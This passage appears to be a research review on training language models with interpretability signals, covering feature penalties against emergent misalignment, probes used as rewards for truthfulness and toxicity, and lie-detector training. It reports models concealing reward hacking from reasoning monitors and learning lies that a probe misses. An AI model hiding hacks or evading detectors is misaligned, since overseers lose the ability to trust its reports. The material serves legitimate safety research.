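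*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also summarizes a similar experiment that included the right control. Removing a persona direction throughout LoRA training reduced broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction left it at 4.4%. When the researchers trained all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model, removing the persona direction reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, and removing a random direction again made little difference. The choice of direction mattered, but more than a third of the misalignment remained in the first case and almost half in the second.

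Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used SAE features in the loss instead. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice and looked for features that had become stronger or weaker than in the original model. They then steered with each candidate and kept 20 features that could both make the original model misaligned and make the misaligned model behave better. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty. For a feature linked to misalignment, the loss was

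loss = prediction loss + λ × (rise above the feature's strength in the original model)²

The penalty is zero unless the feature rises. For features that weaken in misaligned models, it applies to falls instead.

On held-out questions, ordinary fine-tuning made 40% of answers misaligned. The strongest penalty reduced this to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing all the layers after the penalized one gave a similar reduction with almost no loss of coherence. Penalizing the features found with financial advice also worked in other subjects, reducing misalignment by an average of 93% across six of them at a moderate penalty. Penalizing random features, or the features that had changed most, worked less well or not at all. This is good evidence that the reading helped, and in particular that it is worth testing whether the model uses a feature before relying on that feature.

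However, misalignment returned after several passes through the data, even though the penalty was still in place. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the hidden state at the penalized layer with the original model's, the misalignment disappeared, so the cause lay at or before that layer. They also found new features there that could steer the model toward misalignment. Penalizing these as well kept misalignment lower, which suggests that the first 20 features were only some of those that could produce the behaviour.

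A constraint's effect may also disappear when a developer removes it and continues training. Kaczér and colleagues cite such a result for a penalty on departing from the original model's predictions. A little training without the penalty brought back broad misalignment. A proper test of CAFT or BLOCK-EM would also continue training on the harmful data after removing the constraint.

### Probe scores as rewards

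In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims. A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and having a capable model check each one on the web is expensive. The researchers paid for enough checks to train probes, then used the probes for reinforcement learning.

1. Gemma answers questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picks out the factual claims and checks them with web searches.
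2. One probe learns to locate claims in an answer, and another learns to predict which are false. The second had an AUROC of 0.94.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, a separate prompt asks Gemma to maintain, retract or correct it.
4. Two more probes, trained on Gemini's grades, score the retractions and corrections. They read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The reward also depends on whether the response is clear and on topic.
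5. Reinforcement learning updates the weights for 360 steps.

The trained model made 58% fewer false claims than the original when the probes were still running and the best of 32 responses to each flagged claim was used. Of these 58 points, 35 came from inserting the retractions and corrections into the answer, which made the model more careful in the rest of it, and 13 came from the retractions and corrections themselves. Only the other 10 points came from the change in the model's weights, and these remained when it answered without the probes. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 and 63.6), so this 10-point reduction didn't come from saying less.

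To see what the hidden states added, the researchers had the untrained Gemma write 256 responses to each flagged claim. They chose the best response using either the probes or Gemma's written ratings from 1 to 10. The responses chosen using the probes resolved the false claim nearly 15 percentage points more often than those chosen using the ratings. Gemma's hidden states therefore contained information about response quality that was missing from its ratings.

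But this compares two ways of selecting responses, not two ways of training. For training, the natural alternative to the probes is to use Gemini's grades as the reward, which Prasad and colleagues estimate would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 steps. The probes cost about $3,800. The clearest benefit of the reading is therefore a much lower cost rather than a better reward. The probes also learned from Gemini's web searches, so the method does not rely only on what Gemma already represented.

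Training did not usually supply the right fact, either. The probes caught 56% of the trained model's false claims. The model corrected 22% of those, retracted 36%, and handled the remaining 42% badly. As with steering on PopQA, getting the model to admit an error was easier than getting it to give the right answer.

### When training changes the reading

If a developer penalizes a model whenever a probe indicates that it is saying something false, the penalty falls whether the model stops making false claims or the probe stops detecting them. The penalty doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

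Google reported an accidental example in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task properly, reached the model's written reasoning by mistake. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that talk of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

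The model's reasoning suggested a large improvement while its behaviour was getting worse. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably made the model mention hacking less. The comparison doesn't show whether the pressure also caused the extra hacking.

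The incident concerns visible text, not hidden states. A model can act on a thought without writing it down, but it cannot produce an answer without hidden states. Training on a probe might therefore be safer than training on written reasoning, if the probe reads something the model uses. Otherwise, training can change the reading without affecting the behaviour.

### Second probes and frozen copies

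One reply to the objection is to keep a second probe out of training and use it as a check. Wehner and Fritz tested this on Gemma-3-1B in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025). The model wrote several responses to each toxic comment, and the researchers used a probe to choose which response the model should learn to prefer. In a comparison run, they used an ordinary text classifier instead. They then tested two probes they had kept out of training, and trained two new ones on the finished model.

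| Source of the preferences | Toxic responses | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The original model gave toxic responses 23% of the time, so training on the probe changed its behaviour. Toxicity was still easy to read from the model's internals afterwards. The probe did no better than the text classifier, but Wehner and Fritz expected this because toxicity shows in the text. They chose toxicity as a test case for problems that don't show in the text, such as dishonesty. The evidence is limited to one run per method, with toxicity measured on 100 prompts.

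In a second experiment, they added the probe's score directly to the loss while training on toxic comments. This only reduced toxic responses from 38% to 35%. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, while new probes did about as well as before. A developer who can retrain a probe after training may therefore not need to hold one out, at least for a simple trait in a small model.

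Another reply is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, as Prasad and colleagues did. The copy's weights don't change, so training cannot alter how it represents a given text. In their experiment, checks by Gemini confirmed that false claims had become rarer. The reward probes also selected responses just as well when run on the trained model's hidden states, so training had not spoiled the reading.

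A frozen copy is not always enough. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, also ran their probe on the original model, Llama-3.1-8B. They used it to help label 65,000 pairs of honest and deceptive answers. Their scheme gave 1 point for the truth, 2 for a lie the probe missed and −1 for a lie it caught. This was meant to imitate human raters, who prefer a pleasing lie unless something alerts them to it.

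In reinforcement learning, a probe that caught more than about 90% of lies led to mostly honest models, while one that caught less than about 70% led to models that lied more than 85% of the time. If the probe catches 70% of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately scores an average of 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 points per lie, compared with 1 for the truth. The models must therefore have learned to tell lies that the probe tended to miss.

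Deception also stayed low, even with the weaker probe, when training strongly penalised the model for departing from an honest starting model. It stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates when the model learned from fixed pairs of answers instead of its own attempts. Wehner and Fritz also trained on fixed pairs, which may partly explain their good results. Cundy and Gleave's test was harsher than Prasad and colleagues' in one respect, because its labels deliberately favoured undetected lies.

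Cundy and Gleave could tell honesty from evasion because the prompts contained the facts, which let another model check each answer. Developers are most likely to train on a probe when they have no such check. They would then need people to investigate a sample of the trained model's answers, including answers the probe rates as honest.
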